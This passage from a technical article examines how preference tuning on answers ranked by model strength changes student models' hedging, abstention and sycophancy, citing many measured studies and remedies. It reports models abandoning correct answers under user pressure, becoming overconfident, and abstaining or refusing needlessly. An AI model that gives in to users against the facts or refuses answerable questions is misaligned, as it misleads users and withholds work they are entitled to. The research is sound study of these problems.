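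A model can abstain too often and still be overconfident when it answers. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions with an average confidence of 90% but get only 42 right, which puts its accuracy at 70%, 20 points below its confidence. It might also abstain on the other 40 questions even though it knows the answers to 15 of them. Both abstention and overconfidence rose in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model during DPO.

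The form of the prompt also matters, because a model can abstain by choosing an "Unknown" option, but an open question has no such option and the model has to express any doubt in its own words. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, only about 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt when the prompt didn't request one. SFT could therefore teach a model to abstain when given the option, while preference tuning makes it less likely to hedge unprompted.

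### What a strength label adds and removes

Strength labels rank answers by which model wrote them, regardless of how confident they sound. If the two models hedge equally often and in the same situations, hedging doesn't predict which answer is chosen. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would still penalise it. A developer who replaces such a reward model with strength labels could therefore end up with a student that hedges more.

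If the generators hedge at different rates, though, a strength label can penalise hedging much more consistently than people do. Suppose the stronger model hedges in 10% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, independently of each other. When only one answer in a pair contains a hedge, the unhedged answer ranks higher 79% of the time. The same calculation gives 53% for the human-labelled texts that Zhou and colleagues counted.

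There are some signs that such gaps exist. Of the nine chat models that Zhou and colleagues asked to mark their certainty, six used emphatic wording significantly more often than hedges. Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, the lighter version of Claude at the time, did the reverse. The study compared the two kinds of wording in answers to prompts that asked for them, so it doesn't show how often small models hedge in ordinary use. Similarly, Ling and colleagues found that the smaller tuned Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" on answerable statements more often than the larger ones. Training on pairs that rank a large Gemma above a small one would penalise abstention on such statements, and some of the abstention the student lost would be needless.

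The weaker generator's habits may matter more than the stronger one's. Lee and colleagues cite findings that DPO often works more by pushing the student away from rejected answers than by pulling it towards chosen ones. It would then be risky to take rejected answers from a weak model that hedges constantly, even if the stronger model also hedges a fair amount.

Curci and colleagues propose that no irrelevant feature of preference data should help predict the label. Hedging doesn't fit that standard neatly, because a hedge is relevant to quality and its value depends on whether the answer is right. Strength labels would teach the order that Fein and colleagues recommend only if the stronger generator hedged less than the weaker one when both were right and more when both were wrong. Two generators with the same overall rate of hedging could meet that condition or fail it badly, so a developer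 would need to count hedges separately in right and wrong answers.

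## Agreement with the user after preference tuning

Ranking answers by model strength can make the student model more or less sycophantic, depending on which of the two models that wrote the answers gives in to users more often. In most of the pairings tested so far, choosing the larger model's answers made the student more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. However, larger models often give in less when the user proposes a particular wrong answer, so which model gives in more depends on the kind of pressure as well as on the models being compared.

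### Do larger models give in more?

Blank and colleagues cite tests published by Perez and colleagues in 2022 as showing that sycophancy is more common in larger models. In those tests, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which side of an argument the model supports. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in widely used assistants. The study also found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

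Recent measurements within single model families are less uniform. The table shows how often chat models dropped a correct answer in Blank and colleagues' multiple-choice test. The first column of results covers cases where the user only objected, and the second covers cases where the user also named a wrong option.

| Model | User only objects | User names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
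| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

When the user only objected, the largest Qwen3 and Llama models gave in most often, while the larger OLMo 2 model gave in less often than the smaller one. When the user named a wrong option, the largest model in each family gave in less often than the smallest. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B are the generators behind Olmo 3's strength labels. The 32B model's rate of giving in was 13 points higher than the 0.6B model's when the user only objected, and 5 points lower when the user named a wrong option.

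The 0.6B model's near-perfect firmness may come from a tendency to repeat the last option letter in the conversation, rather than from confidence in its answers. A model with this tendency will look firm when the user names no letter and sycophantic when the user names one.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar advantage for larger models when users suggested a specific answer. They asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggestion from the user. Larger models abandoned correct answers for wrong suggestions less often, with most of the improvement between 1 and 10 billion parameters. In most families, larger models also accepted more of the right suggestions, so they weren't simply less responsive to suggestions.

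Other tests give mixed results on the effect of size. Larger models held their position longer in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025). But *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) reports that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the image-and-text models it tested. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least sensitive to social cues, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

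### Sixteen pairings of generators

Blank and colleagues tested whether a student learns this habit from answer pairs labelled by model strength. Besides the original Olmo 3 pairing, they trained students on 15 other pairings from the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo 2 families, including some that used the smaller model's answers as the chosen ones. All the students started from the same Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint, which gave in to 12.5% of plain objections. The table shows a selection.

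| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model gives in | Rejected model gives in | Student gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 1B over 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

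The ratio between the generators' rates of giving in to the user predicted the student's rate surprisingly well for such different models. If $s_C$ is the chosen model's rate and $s_R$ the rejected model's, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in students' rates.

Curci and colleagues' formula defines the propensity gap as a difference, $s_C - s_R$, which would rank some of these model pairings in the opposite order. The gap is 21 points for Llama 8B over 1B and only 13 for Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, yet the Qwen3 pairing changed the student far more. The difference determines how often someone could correctly guess which answer was chosen across all answer pairs. The ratio measures how much more likely an answer that gives in to the user is to come from the chosen model than from the rejected one. It is about 23 to 1 for the Qwen3 pairing and 2 to 1 for the Llama one. The DPO loss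 is smallest when the student's scores match the logarithm of such ratios.

The ratio can't fully explain the changes in sycophancy. If even small changes are counted, its sign correctly predicts whether the student became more or less sycophantic in 14 of the 16 pairings, failing only for Qwen3 14B and 4B in both orders. A simpler rule, that choosing the larger model's answers raises sycophancy and choosing the smaller model's lowers it, is also correct in 14 pairings and fails only for OLMo 2. Students may be learning something else from larger models that makes them give in. One possibility is that they learn to follow instructions, since six of the eleven plain objections include an order such as "Correct yourself" or "Try again".

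The students had almost no direct examples to copy. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs among Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 Instruct pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and both answers in those pairs complied. Students still gave in to the user more often when trained on more strength-labelled pairs, rising from 14.3% of the time with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

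The contrast between chosen and rejected answers also contributes to the increase. SFT on the chosen answers from the full Olmo 3 dataset raised the rate to 21.3%, compared with 31.6% for DPO. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected answers raised it to between 32% and 45%.

### Before and after preference tuning

Yang and colleagues argue that preference tuning is a minor source of sycophancy. They ran three tests on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 at each stage of training. In the first, the user argues for an invented wrong answer to a mathematics or medical question that the model had answered correctly. In the second, the model chooses between two positions after learning the user's views, so a neutral model would score 50%. The third measures how often a model giving advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing. Each cell shows the percentage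 of sycophantic responses after SFT and after preference tuning.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 53.4 → 48.0 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 |
| Social sycophancy | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference tuning raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that most of the sycophancy these tests detect was present before preference tuning. It is weaker evidence about strength labels, because only some of the pairs had them. Three of the four increases came from Olmo 3, where about half the pairs were labelled by strength. Tülu 3 had only judge labels, and SmolLM3 used judge labels for the direct mode that Yang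 and colleagues tested.

Yang and colleagues found only a small increase in how often Olmo 3 gave in, while Blank and colleagues found that giving in more than doubled during DPO. The kind of objection probably explains most of the difference. Yang and colleagues' simulated users argued for a specific wrong answer, and the SFT checkpoint already gave in to such arguments so often that there was little room for an increase.

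Blank and colleagues compared the labels more closely by keeping Tülu 3's prompts and SFT checkpoint but replacing its judge-labelled answers with answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, labelled by model strength.

| Tülu 3 8B | User only objects | User names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After DPO with judge labels | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After DPO with strength labels | 27.0% | 59.7% |

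The student trained with strength labels gave in to a plain objection almost four times as often as the one trained with judge labels. When the user named a wrong option, both kinds of data made the student firmer by a similar amount. The answers and training settings also differed, so the labels alone may not explain the results. Still, training with strength labels can make a student worse at resisting plain objections while making it better at resisting a wrong option the user names.

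### What judges reward

Judge labels have their own bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models questions with an answer suggested by the user. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so a model that agreed with a wrong suggestion had abandoned its correct answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
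|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The two Skywork Qwen models went through the same reward training, but the larger one agreed with wrong suggestions about half as often as the 0.6B model and with right ones more often. Size alone isn't enough, though, since AllenAI's 8B model followed wrong suggestions more often than the 0.6B Skywork model did. The old DeBERTa model abandoned the correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user's suggestion was right.

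Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias with the method that reduced the same models' penalty on hedges. They averaged the internal activity for two contrasting sets of answers and took the difference as a direction, $p$. They then removed the part of each answer's activity, $h$, that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p .$$

Removing the direction works if it represents only the unwanted habit. The direction for agreement also carried useful information, since agreeing with a user who is right is usually correct. Whenever removing it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. A correction would have to use the reward model's information about the question to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

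People's preferences for agreement also depend on whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured agreement in three human-labelled datasets. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, so guessing the label from agreement alone would be right 55.3% of the time. It would be right 54.3% of the time for Chatbot Arena and 50.8% for Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Much of the preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, but Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points.

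### Training for warmth

A student can also become more sycophantic by learning a conversational style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in July 2025). They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone while preserving their meaning and accuracy, then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

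Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. Most of that 11-point increase is therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the rest arises when a correct answer would contradict the user. Three models were trained on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss.

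The study used SFT without strength labels, and it shows that training on style can reduce accuracy even when the developer tries to keep the content fixed. If the stronger generator in a set of pairs is also the warmer one, DPO could teach a similar style, but nobody has tested whether accuracy would also fall. The warm models in the study refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a refusal test wouldn't have revealed their lower accuracy.

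### Less hedging can mean more or less sycophancy

Refusals and abstentions are fairly easy to count because the model either answers or doesn't. Sycophancy is harder to count because it depends on what the user said and who was right. If a model correctly answers "Canberra" and the user insists on Sydney, whether the model hedges is a separate question from whether it gives in.

| | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
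|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | "It's Canberra." | "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra, but do check." |
| Gives in | "You're right, it's Sydney." | "It could well be Sydney. Sources differ." |

A model that faces 100 such objections might keep its answer 60 times and give in 40 times, with 20 hedged replies in each group. If training turns every hedged reply into "It's Canberra", the model gives in 20 times instead of 40. If training turns them all into "You're right, it's Sydney", it gives in 60 times. Either change reduces hedging from 40% of replies to zero.

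Some tests count hedging as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list implicit agreement through hedging as one form of it. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced the social test that Yang and colleagues used, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language. On such prompts, labels that penalise hedging could make a student more direct and, by this measure, less sycophantic.

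Blank and colleagues' test can't show how the two habits interact, because the model must reply with a single letter. The model's first answer is also always correct, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The reversed-label student that gave in only 0.6% of the time might also reject valid corrections.

During DPO, Olmo 3 7B Instruct became more likely to abstain and also more likely to give in to plain objections, so sycophancy doesn't have to come from a loss of caution. A greater willingness to do what the prompt suggests could explain both changes, since one prompt invited the model to abstain and many of the other prompts told it to correct itself.

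A fair test would include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balanced 1,000 DPO pairs this way, using known answers, so that the student wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone. Another group of students learned from the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels, which controls for the effects of training itself. The same design could be used with strength-labelled pairs to show whether a student had become more honest or only harder to persuade, if it also let the student hedge.

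## Ways to stop caution from marking the rejected answer

To keep strength labels from penalising caution, a developer can change the answer pairs, the models that write them or the labelling method, or can repair the student model after training. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from pairs labelled by judges or checked against known answers. The studies by Curci and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues used strength labels but didn't measure hedging, abstention or refusal.

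### Checking the pairs before training

The cheapest step is to count cautious answers on both sides of the data and correct the worst pairs.

1. Group the prompts by subject, and separate those with known answers, those with no answer, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful.
2. Have a language model mark each answer for hedging, abstention and refusal without seeing which one was chosen, and check a sample by hand.
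3. In each group, subtract the rejected side's rates from the chosen side's to get the propensity gaps.
4. Where the right answer is known, find the pairs in which a wrong answer beats an abstention. Drop them or swap their labels.
5. Count again, then train a small student on the corrected pairs and test its caution before paying for the full run.

The choice between dropping and swapping in step 4 matters more than it might seem. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the strong model abstained on 5% and the weak one on 30%. The table shows how many pairs contain exactly one abstention after dropping and after swapping.

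| Pairs in which a wrong answer beats an abstention | Results independent: abstention wins | Results independent: abstention loses | Same questions hard: abstention wins | Same questions hard: abstention loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35 | 285 | 0 | 250 |
| Dropped | 35 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels swapped | 140 | 180 | 250 | 0 |

If the models' results are independent, swapping works better than dropping the pairs. Abstention still loses slightly more often than it wins, but only to right answers. If both models struggle with the same questions, swapping produces a dataset in which abstention always wins, and the student would learn to abstain on everything. In that case, dropping the pairs is safer unless the developer also adds pairs in which a right answer beats a needless abstention.

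Counting finds only the habits someone thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find others. The method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one answer's list from the other's, and trains a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into at most 32 recurring features. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature predicts the label with answer length held constant.

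Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and refusing lowered it by 31 points in votes from Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data, which raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 37% without reducing overall performance.

This is good evidence that correcting labels can undo a penalty on refusals, but the labels came from people. The method should also work on strength labels, because the regression can predict any kind of label and the earlier steps don't use labels. But the features captured only about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the uncertainty that people disliked was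 warranted.

The trial run in step 5 is worthwhile because a pair of generators can fail for reasons that counts don't reveal. In one experiment in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to prefer answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of ZeroSearch, an existing search model, to those from its 3-billion-parameter version. The student's score on a benchmark of multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should select sets of pairs carefully before combining them.

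### Drawing answers from many models

When every pair of answers comes from the same two models, the labels can reflect those models' habits, and using more models might weaken this effect. Curci and colleagues tested this in October 2026 without adding a judge. Size is a poor guide to quality across model families, so they ranked nine models by their scores in instruction following, mathematics and coding, and divided them into three tiers. For each prompt, they picked two different tiers at random, drew one model from each, and marked the higher-tier model's answer as chosen.

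They also tried a simpler pool of the seven generators from their earlier experiments. Three large models wrote all the chosen answers, and four smaller ones wrote all the rejected answers. The table shows the change in each student's average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Student | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
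| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine generators did better than single pairs for three of the four students, but judge labels did better still for all four. Most of the improvement came from instruction following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on the instruction-following benchmark, but its average score on the other six fell. TruthfulQA scores changed by less than one point.

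Pooling cancels a habit only if the habit has nothing to do with a model's rank. Suppose the models in the top, middle and bottom tiers abstain at rates $h$, $m$ and $l$. The three pairings of tiers are equally common, so the top tier writes two thirds of the chosen answers, the bottom tier writes two thirds of the rejected ones, and the middle tier writes the remaining third on each side. The propensity gap is then

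$$\frac{2h + m}{3} - \frac{m + 2l}{3} = \frac{2}{3}(h - l).$$

With abstention rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the gap is about 13 points, and someone who always picked the answer that doesn't abstain would be right 56.7% of the time. With a single pair of one top-tier and one bottom-tier model, the figure would be 60%. Adding models to each tier wouldn't change the result if the average rates stayed the same.

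The pool also has to vary within each subject. If one pair of models answers all the medical questions and another answers all the mathematics, the student can still learn each pair's habits separately. Ranking models by benchmark scores could also favour those that guess, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give.

The developer has to run nine models instead of two, but the extra work is modest because each prompt still needs only two answers. Using a judge would also require a varied pool of models, so a developer can start with tiers and add a judge later.

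### Pairs from one model and pairs chosen by quality

If the same model writes both answers, authorship can't signal which one was rejected. *Learning from One Another* proposes Delta Preference Transfer, which makes the rejected answer by introducing a controlled local failure into a response from the same model. The method needs no judge, reward model or stronger teacher, and it improved student models' mathematical reasoning.

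A developer could adapt the method to honesty by taking an answer that correctly admits ignorance and replacing the admission with an invented fact to make the rejected version. Nobody has reported testing this, and the inserted errors might have a recognisable style of their own. Wang and colleagues' student models had a low rate of harmful answers after training on their own answers, which is encouraging, but a reward model had labelled the training pairs.

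Another option is to keep strength labels but train only on the pairs with the largest difference in quality. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this on 16,500 pairs of mathematics solutions, with the chosen solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones by a 3-billion-parameter model. A judge scored the solutions on five criteria. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap on a single criterion worked about as well as training on all the pairs. On hard mathematics, the student scored 60% with the full set and within 0.65 points of that with the selected sets. The most reliable criterion for selecting pairs was how well each step followed from the previous one.

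A smaller set of clearly better answers should contain fewer pairs that reward a confident mistake. But none of the five ratings covers honesty, and the "signal-to-noise" rating could discourage it. Solutions score lower on that rating if they contain digressions or wordy commentary on themselves, and a judge might count a caveat as one of these. To protect caution, a developer would have to add a rating for whether each expression of doubt was justified.

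The method also gives up some of the savings that make strength labels attractive. Lee and colleagues averaged five ratings per solution, or at least 165,000 judgements for 16,500 pairs. They also recommend making the capability gap between the two generators as large as possible, which is good for reasoning scores but would widen the propensity gap wherever weaker models are more cautious.

### Labels that reward justified doubt

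Developers can also add pairs that teach the student when to be confident. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to break a long answer into separate claims and state a confidence for each. They then built DPO pairs whose two answers made the same claims and differed only in stated confidence.

To make each pair, they checked every claim in one of the model's answers against search results. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the stated confidence and the reasoning behind it. Supported claims received a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to zero. The corrected version became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. The table compares the student before and after DPO on these pairs.

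| Test | Accurate claims | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench (varied user questions) | 78.1% → 82.5% | 0.605 → 0.648 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 83.7% → 89.8% | 0.598 → 0.656 |
| Biographies | 49.2% → 64.7% | 0.618 → 0.688 |

The student's confidence became more informative on all three tests. Its accuracy rose too, although it learned no new facts from the pairs. Calibration error fell from 0.438 to 0.195 on biographies but hardly changed on FactBench (0.157 to 0.159). On LongFact, the gain in AUROC only restored the student's score to about where it had been, at 0.655, before an earlier round of reinforcement learning lowered it.

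Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together with reinforcement learning. This raised accuracy to 83.9% on FactBench, but about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9, because the calibration reward does little to discourage blanket confidence. When 84% of claims are true, a model that states 100% for every claim has an average squared error of 0.16, only slightly worse than the 0.13 it would have if it always stated 84%. Pairs that hold the claims fixed avoid this problem, because the student can't raise its score by changing what it claims.

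Such pairs could supplement a strength-labelled dataset, but making them requires a fact checker and a large editing model. They could also introduce a new shortcut, because the editor rewrote every chosen answer and no rejected one. Its wording may therefore predict the label, just as a stronger generator's style does.

A judge can serve the same purpose if it is told how to treat doubt. For questions with known answers, it could rank a right answer first, an admission of ignorance second and a wrong answer last. For questions with no answer, it should rank an abstention first. People labeling without instructions would probably not rank answers this way, because HH-RLHF's annotators often voted against answers that expressed uncertainty.

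Some evidence supports using explicit rules to label refusals. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabelled HH-RLHF using five safety rules, then trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original human labels. It tested the two models on requests that a model should refuse and on harmless requests that it should answer, and concluded that rules can improve on human labels. But the model trained on human labels already scored 92.4 out of 100 on safety, so the possible gain was small.

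### Removing a reward model's dislike of hedges

Developers who use a reward model to label or filter pairs can alter the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for hedging from its internal activity, using the method that worked poorly for agreement with the user. To find the direction $p$, they compared direct answers with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The activity $h$ for any new answer then becomes

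$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the direction to remove. The amount left along $p$ is $(1-\alpha)(p \cdot h)$. It is zero when $\alpha$ is 1, and when $\alpha$ is 1.5, half the original amount remains with the opposite sign.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 in the correction made all five reward models penalise hedges less. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones when they could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but scored hedged answers higher when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

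They used a similar correction for stated confidence, this time removing several directions, one for each level of confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then computed the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the reward model had picked the right answer. A higher correlation means better calibration.

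| Reward model | Unchanged | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B, from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it by more than 60% for both Llama models. Those two were the best calibrated beforehand, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the directions contained useful information about confidence as well as bias. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 did not lower the correlation for any of the five models, so it is a sensible starting point, but a developer would still need questions with known answers to tune it.

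The method takes little compute because it doesn't retrain the reward model. It can't be applied directly to labels based only on model strength, because no reward model scores those answers. But a developer could use a corrected reward model to recheck pairs in which only one answer hedges. Fein and colleagues did not train any student models with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a student's hedging is unknown.

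### Repairs after preference tuning

When the pairs are no longer available, or changing them would cost too much, a developer can work on the finished student. The best evidence concerns calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave four models already trained with DPO or reinforcement learning a short round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number to make the probabilities less extreme. The table gives the calibration error on new questions from the same three datasets.

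| Model | After preference tuning | With temperature scaling | After the extra SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

Accuracy rose by one to four points, and the models' win rates against GPT-4o on a chat benchmark changed by at most 1.3 points, so the repair didn't undo what preference tuning had taught. On a fourth dataset, which the SFT hadn't covered, the error still fell for every model. But on that dataset temperature scaling, which needs no further training, did as well for Tülu 3 and better for Vicuna.

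Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, which raised Tülu 3's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its calibration error at 0.090, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. They argue that a model can become well calibrated without losing accuracy only while its accuracy is below some threshold.

These models had learned from judge labels, but the repair should also work on overconfidence from strength labels, because it adjusts the probabilities regardless of what made them extreme. However, it adjusts only the probabilities of answer letters. A student that has stopped writing "I think" or "I don't know" would need training examples that contain such phrases.

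Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) show in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that training can teach a model to abstain again. They studied the reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that often follows preference tuning. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number. The model earned one point for a right answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. The table compares training with and without these problems.

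| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the four models regained far more abstention than they had lost, and the effect extended from mathematics to factual questions. The smallest model hardly changed on the word problems until at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, so the results may not apply to conversations without that instruction.

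Reinforcement learning caused the loss in this experiment, and the remedy was part of the same training stage. The experiment therefore shows that a later stage can teach abstention, but not that such a stage would exactly reverse a loss caused by strength labels.

### When the repair goes too far

A model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also abstain on ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues can't rule this out, because all five of their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. On those tests, accuracy fell further as the share of unanswerable training problems grew. When that share rose from zero to 50%, average accuracy fell from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B. The accuracy scores don't separate needless abstentions from wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from new mistakes.

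The reward itself can encourage needless abstention. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable. If a share $u$ of the problems are unanswerable and the model would solve an answerable one with probability $p$, answering earns $(1-u)\,p$ on average and abstaining earns $u$. Abstaining therefore pays whenever

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u} .$$

With 10% unanswerable problems, the model gains by abstaining only when its chance of success is below 11%. With 30%, the threshold is 43%, and with 50%, abstaining is always at least as good as trying. A model that can recognise unanswerable problems doesn't face this trade-off, which may be why Qwen2.5 7B Instruct kept its accuracy at 50% to 53% with every mixture.

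Faulty examples make the problem worse. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems. Any that still had an answer would have rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

Refusals carry the same risk. Safety training made Guan and colleagues' models decline harmless requests more often. A common safeguard is to include both prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* describes pairs in which a refusal is the chosen answer for tasks a model shouldn't do, while refusals count for less on borderline prompts, such as a request to kill a Python process. A developer could treat admissions of ignorance the same way by pairing each unanswerable question with a similar one the student can answer, then marking abstention as chosen for the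 first and rejected for the second.
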